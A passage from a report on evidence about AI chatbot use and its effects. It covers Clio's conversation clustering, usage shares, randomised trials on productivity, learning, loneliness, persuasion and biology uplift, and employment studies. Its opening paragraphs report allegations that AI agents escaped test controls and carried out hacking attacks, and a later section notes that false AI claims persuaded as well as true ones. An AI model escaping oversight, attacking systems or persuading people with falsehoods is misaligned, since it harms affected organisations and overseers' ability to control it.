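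Developers that signed the EU's code of practice also agreed to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models to the EU's AI Office, normally within five days of learning about them. OpenAI took at least ten days to tell Australia about the Medicare incident. The code doesn't cover warnings to Australia, but the comparison suggests OpenAI was slow. Illinois has a law on audits of AI developers, which gives outside checks a legal basis that voluntary arrangements lack.

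Courts offer a further check. California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under the state's consumer protection and public nuisance laws. He alleges that the company assured the public it tested models under strict controls while it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI replied that it had investigated openly, published a technical report and an independent one, and notified the organisations affected. It also complained that the state had singled it out over a problem every major developer has found. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) notes that no court has tested the allegations.

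The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigators, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026). The complaint says the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If the case goes ahead, a judge could order OpenAI to hand over its monitoring logs and internal messages, which would help establish whether its staff missed the warnings or saw them and kept testing.

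## What usage records and adoption surveys show

The logs that developers monitor for misuse are also the best record of what ordinary people ask chatbots for. They are hard to study because there are too many conversations for researchers to read, and because people tell chatbots about private matters such as their health, employers and marriages. Researchers at the large developers therefore use language models to do most of the reading.

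### How Clio sorts conversations

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system Anthropic built for this and shows how the system handles real examples from a public collection. In one example, someone wanted a caption for a short video on why local businesses should use video marketing.

1. *Extract features.* A Claude model summarises the request in a sentence and leaves out personal details. Clio also records features such as the language and the number of turns.
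2. *Group.* Software converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for summaries with similar meanings. An algorithm called k-means picks a set number of centres, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats these steps until the groups settle.
3. *Summarise.* A model reads a sample from each group and writes a title, in this case "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics". It then places the group inside broader ones.
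4. *Apply minimum sizes.* Clio discards groups with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example.
5. *Check for private details.* Another model reads the group summaries and removes any that could identify a person or a small organisation.

In this example, the summary has "digital marketing" where the user wrote "video marketing". The error is harmless here, but every later step uses the summary, so a more serious error could carry through.

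Reviewers at Anthropic compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. They also found that about 3% of the conversations in a group didn't clearly belong there. To test the whole process, Claude wrote 19,476 conversations on 20 known topics, and Clio matched 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 84% for a similar set about harmful topics. The 94% and 84% figures may be too high, because conversations that a model writes to fit a topic are probably tidier than real ones. The summaries' main fault was leaving out some of the requests in long conversations, usually the less harmful ones, which could make harmful use look more common than it is.

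The privacy steps seem to work well on Anthropic's own tests. About 10% of raw conversations contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the summaries, and an automated auditor found none in the group summaries. But the auditor is a language model and could miss the same private information as the model that wrote the summaries.

Minimum group sizes protect privacy by hiding rare uses. If 30 people in a sample of a million asked for help with the same unusual crime, a minimum of 50 would remove them all. For safety work, Anthropic therefore drops the minimum and lets a few authorised staff trace results to accounts. It found a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam this way, although no single conversation had broken Anthropic's rules.

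### What people ask ChatGPT and Claude for

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, chose their categories in advance rather than deriving them from the data. The team, from OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and took one message from each. A model assigned each message to one of 24 categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context because a request such as "10 more" is unclear on its own.

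By mid-2025, practical guidance accounted for about 29% of ChatGPT use, writing for 24%, and seeking information for 24%. In around two-thirds of writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to change text they had supplied. Tutoring and teaching made up a tenth of all messages.

Work-related ChatGPT messages more than tripled between June 2024 and June 2025, from 213 million to 716 million a day. Messages unrelated to work grew faster, so their share of all messages rose from 53% to 73%.

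The sample left out business plans, people who said they were under 18, anyone who wasn't logged in, deleted conversations, and users who had opted out of having their messages train models. The last two exclusions could matter a good deal for sensitive subjects, such as affairs, since people have more reason to delete those conversations.

For the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations every day, whereas earlier editions had each used a single week. In ordinary chats and Cowork, a product for longer tasks, personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Requests about American taxes were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A one-week sample in mid-April would have greatly overstated how often people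 use Claude for tax advice.

Anthropic also classified each conversation by its main output. Explanations were the most common at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%.

### Why the figures disagree

Estimates of how much people use chatbots for programming differ widely:

| Records | Period | What the researchers counted | Share for programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT consumer plans | May 2024 to June 2025 | Requests of every kind | 4.2% |
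| Claude, in an earlier Anthropic study | Published in 2025 | Conversations that might involve a job task | 33% |
| Claude.ai | February 2026 | Conversations by task | 35% |
| Claude chat and Cowork | Spring 2026 | Conversations by main output | About a sixth |
| WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M | From 2023 | Conversations by task | 15–25% |

The first two percentages have different denominators, as Chatterji and colleagues point out. A fairer comparison uses only work-related ChatGPT messages. Technical help, which includes maths and data analysis as well as programming, accounted for 18% of these messages in July 2024 and just over 10% a year later. Programming was therefore much less common on ChatGPT than on Claude, even at work, probably because Claude attracts more programmers. Many programmers also use OpenAI's models through coding tools that the study didn't cover.

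Anthropic's own figures on coding vary too. Coding made up 35% of Claude.ai use in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*, but only about a sixth of chat and Cowork conversations that spring produced code or other technical work. Some programmers may have moved to Claude Code, Anthropic's separate programming tool. The difference probably also reflects how Anthropic classified conversations, because one in which Claude explains a bug is about coding but produces an explanation.

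Estimates of emotional use differ more. A 2025 ranking by Marc Zao-Sanders put therapy and companionship first among uses of generative AI, while Chatterji and colleagues put relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of ChatGPT messages. Zao-Sanders collected examples from Reddit, Quora and online articles, where people are more likely to describe getting help from a chatbot during a divorce than having it fix their grammar. The ChatGPT figure may be somewhat low because each message gets only one category, so a request for help with a letter to an estranged brother could count as writing. People sent 2.6 billion messages each day in June 2025, and 1.9% of that is about 50 million.

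### Collections that anyone can study

Outsiders can check some of this work against WildChat, a public dataset of about a million ChatGPT conversations. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (*WildChat*, 2024) gave people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to share their conversations. They published the conversations with each user's country and a scrambled internet address. Chatterji and colleagues used WildChat to compare their classifier with human judgement, and released its labels for 100,000 public messages. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) used 100,000 English conversations from WildChat to study where chatbots fail users, without needing a developer's permission.

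Public collections of conversations are unusual samples of how people use language models. Many WildChat users wanted prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection, contains more attempts to test what models can and will do. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) attributes this to where its conversations came from: a model demonstration and Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing models.

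WildChat is also poorly suited to tracking people over time. A later version, after some filtering, had 2.52 million conversations from 1.83 million scrambled IP addresses, or about 1.4 per address. One person may use several addresses, and a whole office may share one. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in the later data and uses only conversations from before September 2024 to avoid most of the activity that didn't look like real conversation.

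### Counting people in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated the percentages of users who show signs of serious distress but did not give the total number of users. The counts below are based on an assumed 700 million weekly users, roughly the number ChatGPT had at the end of July 2025.

| What the conversations indicated | Share of users in a week | Approximate number |
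|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 490,000 |
| Explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.05 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.05 million |

Adding these up would count some people more than once, because the same person can show several signs and some people have more than one account.

OpenAI acknowledges that detection errors matter a great deal when a condition is rare. Suppose that 0.05% of users, or 350,000 people, really show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that catches 80% of them finds 280,000. If it also wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else, it adds 210,000 people. The total of 490,000 matches OpenAI's 0.07%, but 43% of the people flagged show no such signs, and the detector misses 70,000 who do.

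You can't tell from a weekly share how many people go through this in a year. For psychosis or mania, the yearly number would be 490,000 if the same users appeared every week and about 25 million if they were different people each time.

These shares also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Some people have suicidal thoughts or psychotic episodes in any given week, and because ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, many of those people will be using it. Someone in crisis at 3 a.m. may turn to a chatbot because nobody is awake to talk to. The shares could be much the same whether ChatGPT had no effect on these people or helped some and harmed others. Telling these possibilities apart requires comparing users with similar people who didn't use ChatGPT, which trials of emotional use try to do.

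OpenAI also reported that clinicians who compared answers in difficult conversations found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from a new version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. This is decent evidence that the answers improved, but it doesn't show how the people who received them fared.

### What people do with the answers

Usage logs don't show the effects of ordinary uses. When a student asks ChatGPT to explain an algebra problem, the log contains the question and the answer. It doesn't show whether the student understood the explanation or just copied it out, or whether they would otherwise have asked a teacher, searched the web or given up. Similarly, the log of a request for an email draft doesn't show whether the draft saved the user ten minutes or whether they deleted it and started again.

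How often people use a chatbot for a task is also a weak guide to how much that use matters. Anthropic examined 207,049 sessions for a study of research use published in November 2026. Data analysis accounted for 33.7% of them, but surveyed scientists said that coming up with ideas and gathering data mattered more to their results, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*.

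For its June report, Anthropic tried to fill part of this gap by linking usage records to a survey of about 9,700 users. In the survey, 86% said AI had made their work faster and 69% said it had improved the quality. However, Anthropic left out anyone with fewer than five sessions in the period, which probably removed many people who had tried Claude and found it useless. About 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women.

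People who handed whole tasks to Claude were more optimistic about their pay and job prospects. Delegating may have given them good reason for optimism, but Anthropic says it can't rule out that enthusiasts delegate more. Checking whether their optimism is justified would require employment data.

### How many businesses use AI

Usage records cover only people who already use a product. The Census Bureau measures how common AI is among American businesses by regularly asking a sample of employers whether they have used it in the past two weeks.

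Until November 2025, the survey question covered the use of AI to produce goods or services, so a plumbing firm that used ChatGPT only to write emails could reasonably have answered no. The Bureau then changed the question to cover use in any business function.

On the old survey question, about 9% of firms used AI in mid-2025, according to the Federal Reserve (2026), and about 10% did just before the question changed. On the new question, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports a figure of 18% for November 2025 to January 2026. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the figure stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026.

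Reported adoption rose from about 10% to 18% when the wording of the survey question changed. It had risen by only about one point in the months before, so real growth can explain only a small part of the increase. Results from the new question alone are a better measure of growth, and they are consistent with a rise of at most about three points by May 2026. The Bureau could measure the wording effect directly by randomly assigning half of firms to each version at the same time.

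Firms predicted their own adoption well on the old question. The Federal Reserve reports that about 9% of firms at the start of 2025 planned to use AI within six months, and about 9% were using it by the end of June. In the survey that produced the 18% figure, firms expected use to reach 22% within six months, but no result up to May was above 20%.

These percentages give every firm equal weight, regardless of size. Larger firms are more likely to use AI, and 37% of those with at least 250 employees told the U.S. Census Bureau that they did. When researchers weighted firms by their number of workers, the share using AI rose from 18% to 32%. This means that 32% of workers were at firms that used AI, not that 32% used it themselves. Some workers at the other firms will have used a chatbot without telling the person who completed the survey.

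### Who controls the records

Surveys can reach people without a developer's help, but detailed records of chatbot use mostly stay with the companies. *WildVis* (2024), which introduces a tool for searching public chat collections, describes these logs as "largely opaque for open research". OpenAI and Anthropic have published useful studies, including findings they could have withheld, such as the number of users in distress. But they decide which questions to study, and outsiders can't rerun the analysis on the original conversations. Outsiders can't do this with Microsoft's Bing Copilot records either, so *Adopt ≠ Adapt* repeats its analysis on the public WildChat dataset.

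In 2024, Gabriel Nicholas argued that researchers should have access to AI usage data, and Merlin Stein, Jamie Bernardi and Connor Dunlop argued that governments should help link efforts to monitor AI systems after release. WildChat shows one way to widen access, by letting users donate their conversations, but volunteers may not be typical users.

The ChatGPT study offers another possible way to study private data. To learn how use varied by occupation, Chatterji and colleagues had a vendor hold job data for about 130,000 users in a "data clean room". The researchers submitted code for approval and received results only for groups of at least 100 people. If the data had included only 99 anaesthesiologists, the system would have hidden them or merged them with other medical workers.

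Independent researchers could use a similar arrangement to study conversations. A university team could write a classifier for signs of distress, test it on WildChat, and have OpenAI run it on its logs and return only the totals. This would let outsiders choose the question without seeing the messages in those logs. OpenAI could still refuse awkward requests, so an independent body would need the power to approve them.

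## Controlled trials of the effects on users

Usage logs can't show what people would have done without a chatbot. Comparing users with non-users doesn't solve this problem, because the two groups may differ from the start. Say that programmers who use a chatbot finish a task in 50 minutes on average, while those who don't take 70. If the users are quick programmers who would have needed only 55 minutes on their own, the chatbot saved them 5 minutes. The other 15 come from who chose to use it:

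difference between groups = effect of the chatbot + difference that would have existed anyway

In a randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly choose who gets the chatbot. Quick programmers are then as likely to end up in one group as the other, so existing differences between the groups are zero on average, even those nobody thought to measure. One group can still get a few more quick programmers by chance, and a confidence interval shows how far such chance differences could have moved the result. The interval narrows as more people take part.

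### Writing and customer service

*Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023) reports an early 2023 trial in which 453 college-educated professionals did two short writing tasks from their own occupations, such as a press release or a delicate email. Between the tasks, a random half signed up for ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). The control group signed up for a document editor, so that both groups had a similar interruption. On the second task, the control group took 27 minutes on average, and the ChatGPT group took 11 minutes less. Graders who didn't know which group a text came from scored the ChatGPT group's work 0.45 standard deviations higher. Chance alone would produce differences this large in fewer than one in a thousand trials.

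The 11-minute saving understates how much time ChatGPT saved the people who used it. Only 80% of the treatment group used it, and so did 10% to 20% of the control group, so random assignment changed whether 60% to 70% of participants used it. If the whole saving came from them, they saved about 16 to 18 minutes each on average.

Most users changed little of what ChatGPT wrote. A third submitted its first answer unchanged, and those who edited were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting it in. Their grades were no higher than those given to unedited ChatGPT output. The trial therefore measured how well GPT-3.5 could do these tasks almost alone more than how well people work with it. The tasks also required neither inside knowledge of a company nor precise facts, and Noy and Zhang expected smaller time savings in real jobs.

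In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied a real workplace but could not use random assignment. A large software company gave some of its customer-support agents a tool, based on GPT-3, that suggested replies during chats. Because the company introduced the tool in stages, the researchers could compare agents who already had it with those who didn't, using data on 5,172 agents. For example, if the first group went from 2.0 to 2.5 resolved issues an hour while the second went from 2.0 to 2.2, the estimated effect would be 0.5 - 0.2, or 0.3 issues an hour. This estimate is correct only if both groups would have improved equally without the tool. If managers gave it first to teams that were already improving faster, the estimate would be too high.

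On average, agents with the tool resolved 15% more issues an hour. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained about 30%, while the best agents got slightly faster but had slightly worse conversations. When the tool broke down, agents who had used it still did better than before they got it, which suggests they had learned from its recommendations.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found a similar split. Using the AI tool cut response times by about 12% for the weakest fifth of agents (95% confidence interval roughly 5% to 19%). For the best fifth, response times rose by about 9%, and the share of customers who had to contact the company again rose by 3.5 percentage points on one of two measures. Perhaps the best agents already know what to write and lose time reading suggestions. These studies at two companies are decent evidence that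 such tools help weaker agents most, but not that this holds in every job.

### Developers who thought they were faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, 2025) reports a trial with 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Each developer therefore worked both with and without AI, which keeps differences in skill between developers from distorting the comparison. When allowed to use AI, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

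Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer when the developers could use AI.

This result is a good reason to be wary of surveys in which users say AI has made them faster, including Anthropic's. It is weaker evidence about programmers in general, because these developers knew their code very well, the projects averaged over a million lines, and fewer than half had used Cursor before. The confidence interval also runs from 2% to 39%, so the slowdown could have been trivial.

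In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools. METR (2026) reported these results:

| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of them, in the second trial | -18% | -38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers in the second trial | -4% | -15% to +9% |

METR considers the second trial unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had chosen not to submit some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but two with AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people less reason to accept working without AI.

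A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if developers hold back the tasks where it would help most. Suppose AI would save 60% of the time on half of a developer's tasks and 10% on the other half, and both halves take equally long by hand. The average saving is 35%, but if the developer submits only the second half, the trial will find 10%. Random assignment can't correct this, because it only makes the two groups of submitted tasks alike.

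*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis of that experiment's data, put the overall speedup at 6%, with estimates from 5% to 25% depending on the tasks and developers. Some of the higher estimates rest on assumptions the analyst deliberately chose to favour AI. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI by early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much more. Neither trial gives a reliable estimate of how current tools affect developers' speed.

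### Practice with a chatbot, exams without one

A student can get more homework problems right with a chatbot and still learn less. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested this with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students in Turkey. One group practised with GPT Base, which resembled ChatGPT running GPT-4. Another used GPT Tutor, which had input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the lead researchers' university. The control group had only ordinary materials such as textbooks.

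During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the control group, which had no chatbot, and those with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher, according to Machine Herald (2026), a news site that uses AI to write its articles. On a later exam without AI, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the control group, while the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the control group.

PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that most students asked GPT Base for the answer, which was right only 51% of the time. They may have done badly in the exam because they hadn't practised or because they had copied wrong methods. GPT Tutor changed both things, since it withheld answers and had help from teachers, so the trial can't show which change prevented the harm.

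*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* had a more positive result. It tested 274 people on four areas of mathematics and found learning gains of 17% with help written by ChatGPT, compared with 1.85% with no help. Help written by human tutors produced smaller gains than ChatGPT's, but the difference was not statistically significant. The results of the two experiments don't necessarily conflict, because reading a worked solution is a different activity from asking a chatbot to do homework.

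### Loneliness and daily use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 people. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked participants to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of three modes of interaction (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended).

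People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more, even after the researchers accounted for how they had scored at the start. This does not show that heavy use causes loneliness, because the researchers did not assign the amount of use. For example, someone who goes through a breakup in the second week may become lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more as a result.

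The researchers randomly assigned people to a text chatbot or one of two voices. People with either voice were slightly less lonely than people with text, with regression coefficients of only -0.04 and -0.03 on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4. These estimates adjust for daily use, which the voices increased, from 4.35 minutes with text to 6.16 with the engaging voice. This adjustment can bring back the bias that random assignment removed, because people who talk to a voice for six minutes may differ from those who type for six minutes.

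Loneliness fell slightly in every group over the four weeks, and so did socialising. Every group had a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain both changes, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge. The trial is therefore useful for comparing chatbot designs, but it can't show whether having a chatbot makes people more or less lonely.

### Persuasion against experts

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people to test whether AI can change people's minds better than skilled humans can. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a person or model that argued for it. The models ranged from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about a non-political topic.

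| Human persuaders | AI's advantage in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 8.2 | 6.7 to 9.7 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 | 4.1 to 7.1 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 4.6 | 3.1 to 6.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 | 4.3 to 7.5 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later trained with the model that had beaten them, but this didn't significantly improve their results.

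The researchers then limited the AI to messages about as long as the debaters' and made it wait about 90 seconds before replying. With these limits, it did no better than the trained debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, from -1.7 to 1.6). Participants were randomly assigned to the limited or unlimited version, so this is strong evidence that speed and length give AI its advantage. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Hackenburg and colleagues think the claims are what persuade people, and the groups of persuaders that made more claims did change more minds. But nobody varied the number of claims while holding length and speed constant, so that explanation is less certain. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

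In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, and conversations with professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for years, but the canvassers usually persuade people by speaking and may have been less effective when typing.

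Most of the effect on attitudes had faded when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. One conversation with a persuasive model therefore seems unlikely to change someone's politics permanently, but these experiments don't show the effect of daily conversations.

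### Nine successes in a biology laboratory

Developers worry that models could help beginners learn dangerous laboratory skills, but most tests of this use written questions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) instead followed 153 beginners in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The staff who assessed the work didn't know who was in which group.

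The main outcome was whether a participant completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with models did (5.2%), and five people without them did (6.6%). The ratio between the two success rates is

(4/77) / (5/76) = 0.0519 / 0.0658 = 0.79

Taken alone, this suggests that models made beginners about a fifth less likely to succeed. To see how little weight it can bear, work out the standard error of the ratio's logarithm:

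√(1/4 - 1/77 + 1/5 - 1/76) = 0.65

Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from 1/4 and 1/5, the terms for the nine people who succeeded, so the total of 153 participants matters much less. Dividing and multiplying 0.79 by exp(1.96 × 0.65), which is about 3.6, gives a 95% interval of 0.22 to 2.8. Hong and colleagues used a more accurate method and got 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% of beginners succeed with the internet alone, the true rate with models could plausibly be from about 1.6% to 17%. Two more successes in the group with models would have put it ahead of the group with only the internet.

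The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but the tasks were far harder than expected. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't mean that the models had no effect.

Other results lean towards a modest benefit. The group with models had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, including 68.8% against 55.3% on cell culture, and tended to get further in each task. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less confidence than a planned one. Still, it makes a very large benefit unlikely for these beginners and these models.

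Between the second week and the eighth, participants with access to language models came to think the models were less helpful, while those without access became more convinced that the models would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

### Newer models, longer use and other people

A trial takes months to plan, run and publish, and developers replace their models in the meantime. The laboratory trial ended almost eight months before Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, so its results offer no reassurance about models of that generation. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate.

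Better models don't always change a result in an obvious direction. GPT Base gave Turkish students the right answer about half the time. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, so students would copy fewer wrong methods, but they might also have even less reason to work out the problems themselves. The model's accuracy alone is therefore not enough to predict their exam results.

Some effects may depend less on which model is used. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combined the results of many studies, found no significant difference between studies that used GPT-3.5 and those that used GPT-4. It attributes this to course tasks rarely needing the newer model's extra abilities. That is plausible, but studies with different models also differ in their students, subjects and tests, and the comparison could miss a small difference.

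The people in trials change too. Most of Noy and Zhang's treatment group had never used ChatGPT, and such a group would be hard to recruit now. Willison quotes a METR team member's point that long use of AI might make programmers worse at working without it. A later trial would then show a bigger speedup, even if the tools were no better, because the comparison group had become slower.

Short trials can also miss effects that build up or wear off. The average participant in the loneliness trial spent about two and a half hours with ChatGPT in total, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to it for two hours every evening. In Noy and Zhang's trial, people who had tried ChatGPT became both more worried and more excited about AI, but these feelings were gone two weeks later. The effect on use lasted longer, with 42% of the treatment group using ChatGPT at work after two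 months, compared with 27% of the control group.

Even a perfect trial of current models can mislead if one person's gain comes at another's expense. Imagine that 100 people apply for jobs and employers have 20 interviews to offer. Researchers give a random 50 applicants a chatbot to improve their applications. Those 50 get 12 of the interviews, and the other 50 get 8. The trial correctly finds that the chatbot raised a person's chance of an interview from 16% to 24%. But if all 100 applicants get the chatbot, there are still only 20 interviews, so the average chance is 20%, the same as if nobody had it.

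Persuasion can work the same way when rival campaigns use equally good models. In customer service, a company whose agents resolve 15% more issues could serve more customers or employ fewer agents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't observe wages or overall demand for labour, and they warn that their study isn't designed to show effects on either. A trial that compares agents inside the company also leaves out people the company decides not to hire.

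## Jobs, output and other population data

A company's trials leave out the people it never hires, but those people still affect national employment figures. Nobody assigned AI to some occupations and withheld it from others, so economists have to find their own comparison. They usually compare jobs that a language model could partly do with jobs it mostly couldn't, starting before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and consider what else changed in those years.

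### How a second cause breaks the comparison

The usual method is called difference-in-differences. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond used it to compare customer-support agents with and without an AI tool, and it works the same way for whole groups of jobs:

estimate = change in exposed jobs - change in other jobs

Suppose jobs exposed to AI employed 1,000 young people before ChatGPT and 940 three years later, while other jobs went from 1,000 to 1,060. The changes are -6% and +6%, so the estimated effect of AI is -12 percentage points. Subtracting one change from the other removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a recession. The estimate is correct only if employment in both groups would have changed at the same rate without AI. Economists can't observe what would have happened after 2022 without AI, but they can check whether the two groups changed at the same rate before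 then.

Now suppose that remote work spread at about the same time, and that employers became less keen to hire beginners they would rarely meet. In this made-up economy, AI lowers young people's employment by 6 points in exposed jobs, and remote work lowers it by 10 points in any job that people can do from home:

| Change in young people's employment | Job done in person | Job possible from home |
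|---|---|---|
| Other jobs | +8% | -2% |
| Exposed jobs | +2% | -8% |

If people can do 80% of exposed jobs from home but only 20% of other jobs, exposed jobs average -6% and other jobs +6%, as before. The estimate of -12 points is now twice the true effect of AI, and collecting more data won't correct it. Comparing jobs within a single column gives the correct effect, -6 points. That requires enough exposed jobs that people do in person, such as bank teller, and enough less exposed jobs that they can do from home, such as family therapist.

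### A 19% gap among young workers

The best-known American evidence comes from ADP, a payroll company. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much a language model could help with their tasks, then split the ranking into fifths.

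Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of jobs and grew about 10% in the other three. If the exposed jobs had kept pace, they would have had 110 young workers for every 100 at the start, but they had 89, a shortfall of 19%. The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, so this isn't evidence of mass unemployment.

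The gap came from less hiring; young workers in exposed jobs didn't leave or lose them more often than before. The falls were concentrated in occupations where people use Claude mainly to do tasks for them, with no similar pattern where they use it mainly to help with their own work. Interest rates and remote work don't obviously explain that difference.

But the two groups of jobs were not moving in parallel before ChatGPT. The most exposed fifth gained about 13 points on the least exposed fifth early in the pandemic, and has since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss reversed the pandemic gain, but the other 17 left the most exposed jobs in a worse position relative to the least exposed than in 2018 and 2019, which a return to normal wouldn't explain.

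Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested other explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in other ways. The intervals below follow from their standard errors.

| What they adjusted for | Most exposed fifth against least exposed, ages 22–25 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | -17.9 points | -25.0 to -10.8 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | -17.8 | -25.8 to -9.8 |
| Remote work | -15.2 | -24.2 to -6.2 |
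| Share of workers with a degree | -9.1 | -19.5 to +1.3 |
| All three | -8.0 | -19.2 to +3.2 |

Adjusting for education changes the estimate most, but it is unclear whether the adjustment should be made. If graduates who studied during the pandemic learned less, employers may have stopped hiring them for reasons unrelated to AI, and the smaller, adjusted estimate is better. But language models are also good at the kind of written knowledge that universities teach. If employers hired fewer graduates for that reason, adjusting for education removes part of the effect that the researchers want to measure. With all three adjustments, the data are compatible with anything from no effect to the whole original gap.

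The payroll sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, its gap was 13.2 points, compared with 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's much broader American Community Survey, where the interval includes zero. The two sources gave very similar results for professional, information and financial services, so the effect may be real in those sectors and much weaker elsewhere. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the gap.

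### The case for remote work

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, think that working from home explains much of the decline in junior hiring. They used online professional profiles and job advertisements to measure the junior share of new hires. When they considered AI exposure and remote work separately, a rise of two standard deviations in either one, roughly the difference between a low-scoring job and a high-scoring one, went with a fall of about 5 percentage points in that share by 2025. When they included both in the same calculation, the effect of remote work remained and that of AI shrank sharply, often to a level they couldn't distinguish from zero.

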